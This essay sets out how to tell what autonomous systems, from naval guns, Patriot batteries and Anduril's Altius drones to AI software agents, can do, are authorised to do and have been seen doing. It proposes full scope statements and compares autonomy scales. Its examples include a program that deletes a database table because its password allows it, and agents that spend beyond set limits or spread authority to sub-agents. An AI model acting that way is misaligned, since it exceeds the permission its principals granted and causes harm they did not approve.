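# Describing what autonomous systems are authorised to decide, in limited defensive use and in general use

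## Authority, capability and observed use

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes some decisions and acts on them without waiting for a person. Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades. More recently, companies have begun to give software maintenance and office work to AI programs that act without approval at each step. An accurate description of either kind of system has to cover what it can do, what somebody has permitted it to do, and what people have seen it do. These are separate facts, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

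According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx, a warship's last-ditch gun, can search for, evaluate, track and engage missiles and fast aircraft on its own, and then check whether it hit them. The missile may be seconds away, and the Navy wanted responses faster than human reactions, as Kunstmann explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025).

A company might give a software agent (an AI system that chooses its own steps and works through software tools) administrator access to its computers. The company's website is slow, and a manager types "fix the problem". The agent could restart a server, delete old records to free space, undo last week's update, rent more computing power or write to customers, but the manager hasn't mentioned any of these actions.

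The gun is much more lethal than the agent, but its permission is far easier to write down. Roughly, it may fire at certain kinds of incoming object while the crew has it switched to automatic. Anyone writing a similar sentence for the agent would first have to ask the manager many questions.

### Three terms

Authority is permission from an identifiable person or body for a system to make a decision and act on it without further approval. Capability is what the system can technically do, whether or not anyone has permitted it. Observed use is what people have seen or reported the system doing in particular circumstances.

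Capability exceeds authority when a payments program could settle any invoice but the finance director lets it settle only those under $500. Authority exceeds capability when a warehouse manager lets a robot work every aisle day and night, but its cameras are useless in the dark. Observed use exceeds authority when a program that is allowed only to suggest changes to a database deletes a table because its password also permits deletion. The deletion shows that the program could delete the table, but not that it was allowed to.

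A system must be capable of anything it has actually done, but reports of its use can overstate what it can do. An onlooker may think a drone picked its own target when a distant pilot steered it throughout, and there is a dispute of roughly this kind about the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. It is more common, and easier to overlook, for a system to be able and authorised to do something that no one has yet seen it do.

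Some companies already rate what an AI system can do separately from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each AI agent both ratings. Reviewers assess capability first, and the result caps the freedom they may grant. If they then judge the risk unacceptable, they lower the permission, even for a very capable system. If the risk remains unacceptable at the lowest level, where people start every action themselves, the company should not deploy the system in that form. The cap is a rule for granting permission, so a careless manager elsewhere could still authorise a system to do work beyond its capability.

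### The Altius drones

Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, is a real example of a system that can do more than it is authorised to do, but it also shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish either capability or authority. The drone launches from a tube, unfolds its wings and flies as a small aircraft. Armed versions can circle for a long time before diving into a target. Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), an NPR report, describes how users can program the drone before take-off to search for, find and strike a target with no remote pilot. When Anduril introduced the armed versions, it said that Altius had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike" and target recognition, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*.

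Users apparently let the drone decide less than this. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that, once the drone has identified a potential target, an operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. On that account, an Altius is authorised to search, track and complete an attack once ordered, but not to decide whether to attack.

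In several other accounts, a person also orders the strike. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told Australian Defence Magazine that one person, usually a helicopter pilot some miles back, might manage a dozen or two of the drones. When a drone finds something, the pilot gets an alert and can order it to circle or push a button to have it or another drone strike. In a US Army exercise, a soldier labelled an air-defence site hostile and then authorised an Altius to hit it, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023). Anduril told The War Zone for *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) that the operator orders the strike and onboard software carries out the final stage.

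These accounts agree, but nearly all of them come from Anduril, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A manufacturer can build a request for approval into its product, but the armed force that flies the drone decides whether its soldiers have to use that feature. None of these accounts quotes an order or a manual from such a force.

Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and Luckey told NPR that Anduril's drones are hard to stop because they need no guidance after launch. But a drone with no link cannot send an alert or receive an operator's command. On such missions, soldiers may pick the target before launch, part of the link may survive, or the drone may decide for itself. The published accounts do not establish which. They support at most a dated and attributed statement: Anduril's chief executive reportedly said in 2023 that an operator decides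 each Altius strike.

Capability claims need the same label. People working closely with Ukraine's military told NPR, off the record, that many new weapons from various companies had not performed as advertised. Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, reports a run of bad news about Anduril's crashing drones and testing mishaps, which the company defended as innovation by trial and error.

General declarations add little on either side. The chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told NPR that AI weapons are "not about taking humans out of the loop", and in an interview with The Ringer he spoke of leaving people free to make informed decisions. Both remarks describe an aim, and neither is specific enough to establish whether a drone was authorised to carry out a particular strike.

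Even when the facts about the Altius are agreed, whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how the Pentagon's definition is read. The definition covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The word "can" points to capability, and on Anduril's claims the Altius would qualify. Just Security reads the definition as requiring that the weapon be both able and authorised to do this. It therefore describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users reportedly operate as a semi-autonomous one, engaging only targets an operator has selected.

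### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency has long dealt with the gap between what someone permitted and what others think they permitted. It covers people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and purchasing managers. The person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which summarises American agency law, distinguishes two kinds of authority.

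An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action taken. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Both tests require a reasonable belief that goes back to the principal, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) points out, but they differ in whose belief counts.

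Suppose a shop owner privately tells her buyer to spend no more than $5,000 on any order, then writes to her suppliers that he handles all purchasing. He orders $8,000 of stock. He had no actual authority to place that order, but a supplier who didn't know about the limit has a good argument that he had apparent authority. If that argument succeeds, the owner must pay.

The supplier's argument depends on the owner's letter. It would fail if the buyer had only announced that he could spend what he liked. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. The same reasoning applies well to machines. Someone who watches a drone strike with no visible human involvement has seen only what the drone did. To learn what it was permitted to do, they need to know what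 the people in charge said, ordered or switched on.

Under another rule in the Restatement, when a principal withdraws an agent's actual authority, the agent's apparent authority lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority continues. A company creates the same kind of gap between what its software agent may do and what customers believe it may do if it quietly narrows the agent's permissions but leaves the old description on its website.

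The analogy does not extend to the agent. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act, owes the principal loyalty and has a duty to stay within actual authority. Software, including what engineers call an "AI agent", is not a legal person and cannot owe such duties.

The difference matters in practice because much of the law of actual authority depends on what a reasonable agent would understand. An employee told to "fix the problem" knows that her employer does not want the billing records wiped. If circumstances change so much that she should realise her employer would no longer agree, her authority ends even if nobody tells her. An AI system may often guess correctly what the company would want, but its guess does not define what the company permitted. For a machine, actual authority has to mean what an identifiable person or body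 allowed, and someone has to have decided beforehand what the system may do in cases the instructions don't cover.

The distinction between authority and capability also applies to delegation, the passing of authority to another system. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. A program's capability to start another program and hand over its passwords does not establish whether anyone permitted the second program to use them.

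### Lists, goals and modes

Enumerated authority permits a system to make only listed decisions under listed conditions, so anything unmentioned is forbidden. Open-ended authority lets the system do whatever its goal requires, except what someone has expressly excluded. The ship's gun has enumerated authority, while the software agent has open-ended authority if "fix the problem" was a serious grant of permission.

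One of the upper levels in the scheme that Zheng and colleagues describe is close to open-ended authority. People set goals, success criteria and limits in advance and do not approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at this level to come more often from errors in the design or the instructions than from badly executed steps. That seems right, since whoever writes the limits has to foresee the harmful actions the agent might take. For example, an agent forbidden only to delete customer records could still encrypt them and lose the key.

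An agent restricted to a list of permitted actions will leave a website down if the only repair that would work is not on the list. Authority can also be enumerated but barely limited if the list includes an item as broad as "run any command". The system must also correctly recognise the things on the list. A gun authorised to fire only at incoming missiles will still fire at an airliner if its sensors mistake the airliner for a missile.

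Many systems can be set to more than one operating mode. The mode determines which decisions the system makes itself and which it leaves to a person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a demonstration of Anduril's software for combat drones in which planners could draw a boundary for a patrol, require the drones to request permission before engaging, and choose from ready-made behaviours. In the simulated fight that followed, the software requested approval to intercept an approaching aircraft and again to engage an aggressor that had entered a no-fly zone. An engineer approved both requests by voice.

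A drone can be accurately described as requesting approval before it engages when that setting is on, but a full description would also say who may turn the setting off. An operator may also select a mode that the commander has not allowed, in which case the drone follows its settings but acts outside its authority.

### Approving an action and being able to stop it

Military writers often say a person is "in the loop" if they must approve an action before the system takes it, and "on the loop" if the system acts without approval while they watch and can intervene to stop it. A system with a person on the loop is operator-supervised.

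The two roles differ most when the operator does nothing, whether distracted, asleep or cut off by jamming. A system that needs approval then holds its fire, while a supervised one goes ahead. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop" and elsewhere promoted its "man-in-the-loop" targeting. A buyer who treated the two terms as equivalent would be wrong about what happens when the link fails.

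Supervision can be adequate when the operator has time to intervene. Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, flew its test route and landed by itself after an operator pressed a button to launch it. In a statement quoted by Janes, an Anduril executive described the operator as "on the loop" but not in it. On a test flight, that operator has minutes to notice trouble. When a missile is seconds from a ship, the power to stop a gun is much less useful, although it still lets the crew cut short a mistaken burst or prevent the next one.

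It also matters whether people can undo the action. Zheng and colleagues contrast an AI agent that sends control commands to a chemical plant with a coding agent whose changes to a shared code repository people can reverse, so someone who steps in late can still repair the code.

A person's approval covers only the decision put to them. In Anduril's description of the Altius, for example, the onboard software takes over after the order to strike. Approval also does not show how much the person knew. A pilot who receives alerts from two dozen drones approves each strike in the same formal sense as a pilot who has watched one target for an hour.

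### What "narrow" can mean

People often defend an autonomous system by calling it narrow. The word can describe the system's task, the area where it works, or its power to act, and a system can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The ship's gun has a narrow task and works close to its ship, but it can use lethal force without anyone's approval. An armed Altius can cover a wide area, with a maximum range of about 400 kilometres according to Australian Defence Magazine, but it has no power to decide on a strike if the company's account is right. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but has no access to other software has a very broad task and almost no power to act. The agent with the slow website has one problem to fix, inside one company, but can alter or erase anything its administrator password opens.

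## What a complete statement of scope contains

A scope statement describes which decisions a system may make, about what, under which conditions, with which human role and on whose approval. An officer who has just joined the crew needs this detail to know whether the ship's gun may fire at a drone, or whether its permission expires tonight. Calling the gun "narrow" would not answer either question. The table below is a scope statement for a gun like the Phalanx. All its values are illustrative because navies keep the real settings secret.

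| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | When to open fire on a tracked object, and when to stop |
| Objects | Anti-ship missiles, which the gun recognises as anything flying faster than 200 metres per second |
| Actions and maximum effect | Bursts of up to 100 rounds, and no more than 300 rounds at one object |
| Triggering conditions | The crew has switched the gun to automatic, the object's predicted path passes within 200 metres of the ship, and the object sends no friendly identification signal |
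| Place, time and number | Objects within 1,500 metres; never in port or towards escorting ships; for 30 minutes after the crew switches to automatic; at most four objects in that time |
| Human role | The weapons officer on watch can stop the firing but need not approve it |
| Further delegation | None |
| Grantor, version and expiry | The captain, under the fleet commander's orders; software version 4.2; until the patrol ends on 30 June |

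### The fields

The crew decides when the ship is in danger and switches the gun to automatic, and the gun decides only when to fire. Without the first field, a reader might assume that the gun makes both decisions. Readers can make the same mistake about office software. A program that "handles refunds" might decide which customers deserve a refund, or it might only pay refunds that a clerk has approved.

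The objects field should describe things as the system detects them. A radar can't measure whether something is a missile, only features such as its speed and direction. If the entry were "anti-ship missiles", a reader would not realise that airliners also pass the speed test and that the gun relies on the limits on path and distance to avoid firing at them. For software, the objects include the people whose affairs the system may act on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting.

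A statement that permits an action should cap its effect, because readers will otherwise imagine the usual size. Someone who reads that an agent "may issue refunds" pictures $50, not $50,000. The entry should also record whether people can undo the action, since approval does not make it reversible. A company may be unable to recover deleted data even if a manager approved the deletion, and nobody can recall the rounds a defensive gun has fired. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the software tool does and how practical a rollback would be.

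If the statement left out the triggering conditions, the gun would appear to be authorised to fire at any missile in range, even one that would pass well clear of the ship. A software agent that clears storage space might start by itself whenever a disk is 90 per cent full, but readers tend to assume that software acts only when somebody asks it to.

Limits on the number of actions are easy to forget because each permitted action can look harmless. An agent that may refund up to $50 without asking could still give away $500,000 in 10,000 payments. Without a time limit, permission to act in one dangerous strait looks permanent. For software, the limit on place specifies the accounts and machines on which the agent may act.

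A phrase such as "user approval" is too vague to describe the human role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. Under that definition another program could give the approval, while most readers would assume that a person does. It is better to name the post of the person who must approve, as the gun's statement does, and to add what the system does if nobody answers.

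If a statement of scope leaves out delegation, its other limits can become ineffective. For example, if an agent that may spend $500 starts ten more agents with the same allowance each, they can spend $5,500 between them, but a reader would assume a ceiling of $500. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale that makes delegation a separate permission. A system at the fourth level may act on its own within set bounds, and only a system at the fifth may also pass bounded authority to others. The gun's entry for delegation is "none", so it may not hand a target to another ship's gun.

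A complete statement names whoever gave the permission, because people otherwise infer permission from technical access. Shi and DiFranzo list this among the failures that follow when documents leave out who authorised what. The statement also identifies the system's version, because an update can change what the gun classifies as a missile while the crew's switch stays in the same position. It includes an end date, because without one people will go on relying on it. Shi and DiFranzo call it "autonomy creep" when a system's scope grows through defaults, remembered permissions or fewer requests for approval.

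### Scope as a set

Filling in every field is not quite enough, because the entries depend on each other. Suppose the captain also lets the gun fire at slow drones, but only after the weapons officer approves. If the statement lists the objects as "missiles and drones" and the human roles as "supervision and approval", a reader could pair drones with supervision and conclude that the gun may fire at them without approval.

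A precise statement therefore has to permit combinations of entries, each of the form

(decision, object, action, conditions, limits, human role).

One permitted combination for the gun is to fire a 100-round burst at a missile, in automatic mode, when the missile is 1,200 metres away and on course to hit, and the weapons officer is watching. The system's scope is the set of all combinations the grantor permits. Delegation counts as an action, since it means starting another system or giving it orders. The statement gives the grantor, version and expiry separately from the combinations, to establish who permits the set, which software it covers and how long it holds.

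Whether a burst stays within a limit of "at most four objects" depends on how many objects the gun has already fired at, so the combination must include that number. Firing at a fifth missile then falls outside the set, even if that missile is identical to the first.

One system's scope is broader than another's if it contains every permission in the other's scope and at least one more. This definition works only if permission to act without approval includes permission to act with it. Otherwise, it would fail to count the scope of a gun that may fire at missiles without approval as broader than that of a gun that needs approval first.

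If the captain extends the gun's reach from 1,500 to 2,000 metres and changes nothing else, its scope becomes broader. But suppose she also cuts the number of objects it may fire at from four to two. Only the old orders allow the gun to fire at a third missile 1,000 metres away, and only the new ones allow it to fire at a first missile 1,800 metres away. Neither set of orders allows everything the other does, so neither scope is broader, even though both belong to the same gun.

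Feng and colleagues compare two AI agents. The first can use only a calculator, but it runs in the background and processes large volumes of sums unsupervised. The second has many tools and asks its user for feedback before continuing. They describe the second as having more agency, meaning more capacity to act on an intention, but less autonomy. Neither agent's set of permitted actions contains the other's, because the first may do sums that nobody checks and the second may do many things that a calculator can't.

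Mathematicians call this a partial order, in which some pairs have a larger and a smaller member and other pairs have no ranking. A single numerical scale can't represent that, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Someone could force a ranking by counting combinations, but the totals would depend on how finely they divided the cases. They could instead add up the worst harm each system might do. That may be useful, but they would have to decide how a wiped customer database compares with a sunken fishing boat, and they can't work that out from the scope statements.

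### What the main scales measure

The best-known scale, from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), has ten levels of automation. In the version later writers usually quote, the person does everything at level one. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level seven it acts and then informs the person, and at level ten it acts and ignores the person.

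This scale describes the human role in detail, but little else. The gun might be at level six against a slow missile, because the weapons officer has time to hold fire, and nearer seven against a fast one. A dishwasher that beeps when it finishes is also roughly at level seven.

A single level also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level for each. By Anduril's account, the Altius drone leaves only the choice to attack to an operator, so it would be low on choosing an action and high on the other three. The ship's gun in automatic mode is high on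 all four.

The four levels would tell a buyer more about the Altius than a single level would, but they still omit what the drone may attack, how many times and on whose orders. Parasuraman and colleagues were trying to help designers choose which functions to automate, not to record permissions. Their main test was the effect on the performance of the people involved.

Unlike the older scales, SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of self-driving, pairs the level with an operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which the makers designed the system to work. At level three, the car drives itself inside that domain, but a person must take over when prompted. At level four, the car handles problems inside the domain without a person's help, if necessary by stopping safely. Only level five has no such limits on where and when the system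 can drive.

The level alone can therefore mislead, because a system with a higher level may have a much smaller domain. A level-four shuttle might circle one university campus at 25 kilometres per hour, while a level-three car can drive itself on every motorway in a country.

The domain covers much of what a scope statement needs to say about conditions, place and time, but it describes what a system is designed to handle rather than what it is authorised to do. A city can ban the shuttle from a street that its makers designed it to handle, and a careless company can send it out in weather they didn't design it for. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the driving levels to company software and adds permission. The domain becomes the range of cases that a company policy covers, and a return to a stable earlier state replaces the safe stop. At level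 three, the software may carry out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and must pass cases outside its domain to people. Highly critical acts require level four.

Feng and colleagues base their scale entirely on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They illustrate it with an agent that is asked to research the economic impact of generative AI, using the same model and tools at every level. At level one, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At level four, the agent interrupts the user only for things like passwords and consequential decisions. At level five, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene. The example supports their claim that autonomy is a design choice, since a developer could build all five versions with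 the same model and tools.

They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify the maximum level for that model with those prompts and tools in that environment. If the developer later adds a tool that can change a database, the certificate may no longer be valid and need renewal. This deals well with the version field, which most scales ignore. But the certificate would not cover how much money the agent may move or whose records it may change. The certifier also isn't the grantor, so the owner of an agent with a level-four certificate must still decide whether to give it access to the payroll.

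Another problem is that the test Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning a level comes close to measuring capability, which they set out to keep separate from autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level five if it scores above a threshold. If it fails, the user helps a little more in each round until it passes. But an agent's owner may want it to ask first even when it needs no help.

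Zheng and colleagues avoid that confusion because their Allowed Autonomy Level, the permission half of the ExxonMobil scheme, measures authority directly. They judge one of the company's systems, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, capable of level four but allow it only level three, because an uncontrolled repair could corrupt dependent data. Another system, which helps oilfield engineers interpret reports, could operate at level three but may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well.

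Each level of the scale combines a human role with a size of task, from a single local task at level one to running an organisation at level five. A system's human role and task size can fit different levels. The ship's gun has a task as small as any at level one, but it acts irreversibly and without approval, which is allowed only from level four. The scale is meant for office and industrial software, so its poor fit with a gun is not a fault, but a small program that sends payments on its own would be just as hard to place. Level three is also loosely defined. A system qualifies if people approve its actions, if they can reverse them, or if there are safeguards for actions taken without explicit approval, so two level-three systems could differ on whether anyone approves their actions.

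The same level number means different things on different scales. At level two on Feng's scale, the user works alongside the agent, while at level two on Zheng's, the system only gives advice. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a system at the corresponding level, A2, may act once a person has approved. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which level two means a system can perform a range of tasks rather than just one. A contract that permits "level two autonomy" without naming the scale therefore leaves the system's authority almost entirely undefined.

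### One level or many kinds of action

Organisations still have good reasons to want a single level. A company with 300 AI agents can't ask its directors to read 300 scope statements, but it can require their approval for anything above level three. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels for this kind of purpose and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Zheng and colleagues add that lawyers and risk managers have to use these schemes alongside engineers, and warn that people will apply a scheme inconsistently or ignore it if it is too complicated.

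Those are reasons to use a level to decide how closely to examine a system, but the level still has to track what could go wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents in its study at about level two of a six-level scale, but they could send email, manage files and run shell commands, which are direct instructions to a computer's operating system. They ranked low because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to a person. A company that gave low-level systems only a light review would have approved agents with broad access and poor judgement.

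One remedy is to use two scales. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* gives each system one level for where people check its work and another for how far its actions can reach. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes how independently an agent acts from its "action space" (its tools, its permissions and the systems it can contact). Two levels would separate the calculator agent from the one with many tools, but not an agent that may email only colleagues from one that may email only customers.

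Shi and DiFranzo argue that documentation should classify actions instead of assigning one level to the whole agent, because the same agent can do both trivial and consequential things. They suggest separating read-only inspection, reversible local edits, messages to outsiders, payments, acts in somebody's name and changes that are hard to reverse. For each class, the documentation would give the permission required, the warning signs, where a person or rule can stop the action, and how to repair a mistake. The agent with the slow website might read logs freely, restart a server and then report it, and delete records only with the manager's approval.

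This is much closer to a set of permitted combinations, since each class gets its own human role and limits. It would also supply information that published documents often lack. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on systems that act on people's behalf. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools through which the system acted, but only 17 clearly described the boundaries of its authority. Only 6 made clear where someone or something could halt a consequential action before it happened. One person did most of the coding, and the sample favoured detailed sources. Many of the papers were also about other subjects, and companies may have internal controls that they don't publish. The figures therefore show only that an outsider who reads this literature will learn more about what agents can do than about what they are authorised to do.

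Classifying actions one at a time can permit combinations that the company never meant to allow. For example, an agent with permission to read customer files and email suppliers could email a customer's file to a supplier. The statement can prevent this by making permission to send email depend on the source of the information. But someone has to think of that case first, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with every tool the agent receives.

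A company can keep its levels if it attaches them to classes of action. The website agent would then have one level for reading logs and a lower one for deleting records, and the directors could still require their approval for any irreversible action above level three. An investigator would still need the full statement to find out whether a particular deletion was within the agent's authority.

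## What defensive weapons are authorised to decide

Armed forces do not publish full statements of what their defensive weapons are authorised to decide, so outsiders have to reconstruct this from doctrine, ministers' answers, sales material and inquiries into mistaken shootdowns. They can fairly easily learn from these sources which steps of an engagement a weapon can perform by itself, but it is much harder to find out which mode a crew used on a given day and who had approved it.

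### The steps of an engagement

Most air defence weapons follow the same sequence, which Bode and Watts (2021) describe in *Meaning-less Human Control*. The radar detects an object and tracks it, measuring its position repeatedly to work out its speed and path. A computer then classifies the object by comparing the track with stored criteria and with the zones in which the weapon may fire. Some systems also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. The weapon fires, the system checks whether it hit, and the firing has to stop at some point.

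In manual mode, the operator authorises the launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria, while the operator supervises and can abort. The table below compares Phalanx in automatic mode with the two modes of Patriot, a US Army missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. The Patriot columns draw mainly on *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and writes in his own name.

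| Step | Phalanx, automatic | Patriot, semi-automatic | Patriot, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Gun | System | System |
| Classify | Gun | System, then the crew judge whether the object is hostile | System, then the crew if they have time |
| Rank | Gun | System | System |
| Fire | Gun, once the crew have switched it to automatic | System, only if the crew authorise it | System, unless the crew prevent it |
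| Assess | Gun | System | System |
| Stop | Gun or crew | Crew can abort a missile in flight | Crew can halt the launch or abort a missile in flight |

The two Patriot modes differ mainly in the firing row. If the crew does nothing, the battery may let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode or shoot down a friend in automatic mode. Patriot has a separate setting for automatic or manual identification, so "the battery was in automatic" can be an incomplete description.

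### Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome

Official accounts of Phalanx agree on its capability. The U.S. Navy's fact file lists the functions it performs automatically, from searching for targets to checking for a hit. Bode and Watts report that British doctrine, since withdrawn, described the gun as destroying incoming rockets within "very limited parameters". Neither document shows that a particular captain has allowed automatic fire.

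In 2014, the British minister Lord Astor told Parliament that a human authorises every release of weapons in UK operations. He mentioned the Phalanx gun as an exception to the practice of having people find the targets, but added that a human must still authorise its release. Watts told a parliamentary inquiry in 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that the Phalanx guns on British ships can engage missiles without immediate human supervision once the crew activates automatic mode. Nobody authorises individual bursts in that mode, so Lord Astor's statement fits it only if activating the mode counts as authorising every burst that follows.

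Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and missiles, and can defend a whole group of ships. The U.S. Navy calls it an automated system designed to work "from detection to kill". According to Bode and Watts, crews can run it in automatic mode "in certain circumstances", and a scope statement would have to list those circumstances. The known Aegis mistakes described at the end of this section came from people's judgements about what the radar had found.

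Commentators often group these weapons together. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot alongside the Harpy, a drone that hunts for enemy radars. It describes all four as able to select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. This description covers capability but omits a large difference in scope. Phalanx waits for something to approach the ship, while a Harpy flies out to look for a target.

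Much of the public argument about Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets, comes from campaigners. In a 2012 report quoted by Bode and Watts, Human Rights Watch wrote that people have seconds to accept or override the computer's plan in such systems, if they are involved at all. In 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited the chance to override as one reason Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to be under adequate human control. Campaign documents can't settle whether the operator must approve each plan or can only override it, but an Israeli order or manual could.

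### Patriot's changing permission

The Army has changed its position on Patriot's automatic mode more than once. Hawley recounts that engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person gave Safeguard the go-ahead, its computer controlled most of the battle. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more friendly aircraft, and Hawley's early studies supported the view that its software was too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode, although the system had a switch for it.

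Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to take part in every step. He objects that the Army came out of that war far too ready to rely on automatic mode, and that the mode gives operators very few points at which they can influence the system.

The Register (2004) quoted sales material in which Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, listed "man-in-the-loop (human) override" among the system's key features. The phrase could mean that a person must approve each launch or only that a person can prevent one.

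### Why people authorise the mode in advance

Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and a ship's radar first detects it 15 kilometres away. The crew has 50 seconds, which is enough for an officer to look at the display and approve a shot. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has about 12 seconds for each. If a missile comes out from behind an island 3 kilometres away, the crew has 10 seconds, including the time it takes to notice the missile.

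Manufacturers have built defensive weapons to handle fast attacks and many targets at once. Bode and Watts found reported response times of around six seconds, from detection to engagement in automatic mode, for several short-range systems. The longer-range Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. No operator could consider 36 proposed shots separately in a few seconds. For similar reasons, US policy exempts some supervised defences from a senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

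Advance permission is useful when there is little time to decide, but it only works if someone can describe the targets beforehand. Few aircraft share a ballistic missile's path and speed, so officers can load criteria that a radar can apply. They could not do this for "hostile person", because whether someone is hostile depends on what they are doing and why. Even for missiles, the criteria replace a judgement that someone would otherwise make at the time, so a friendly aircraft that matches them is in danger.

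A captain who switches the system to automatic for ten minutes during an attack therefore authorises much less than one who leaves it on all day near an airport. Bode and Watts credit Maya Brehm, who read a draft of their report, with the point that a longer period in automatic mode gives the surroundings more time to change. A longer period may also let the system engage more targets before a person next intervenes.

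Staff also decide where the weapon may fire by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and marking the areas to defend. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land, a US military spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. People had chosen which areas to protect, and the computer predicted the landing points.

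### A catalogue of 28 systems

*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. An earlier dataset from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute covered 56 systems, but Watts and Bode wanted more detail on each system and on how upgrades had changed the operator's work. Eleven of the 28 systems are short-range weapons like Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles.

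The researchers chose systems from the main developers, dating from the 1970s onwards. They deliberately included weapons that campaigners had called unproblematic, such as Iron Dome, as well as weapons that had shot down airliners. The sample isn't random, so the share of entries with a given feature is a poor guide to air defence systems in general. Each entry covers the system's range, targets, upgrades and reported automatic functions. Where they could find the data, the researchers also recorded the system's response time and the number of targets it could handle at once, as indirect measures of how much control an operator could have.

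Bode and Watts conclude that designers have gradually transferred tasks to machines and that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. The most extreme example is an Indian missile defence system whose developers said it might need a person only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts argue that human control has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions, because operators lack the time or understanding to question the computer, and that this sets a precedent for newer weapons.

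The catalogue is better evidence of how the machines have changed than of how the operators have. A six-second response time shows what a weapon can do in automatic mode, but its crew might keep it in manual all year. Most of the direct evidence about operators comes from Bode and Watts's separate case studies of four systems, which they selected because each had shot down the wrong aircraft. Those cases establish that supervision can fail badly, but not how often it works.

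The researchers ask readers to treat the entries as indicative because their sources, which include manufacturers' marketing, government fact sheets and press reports, have limits. Manufacturers may exaggerate and are unlikely to publicise failed tests. "Autonomous" sometimes means only that a unit can operate apart from the rest of an air defence network. The rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire, are usually secret and can change during a conflict.

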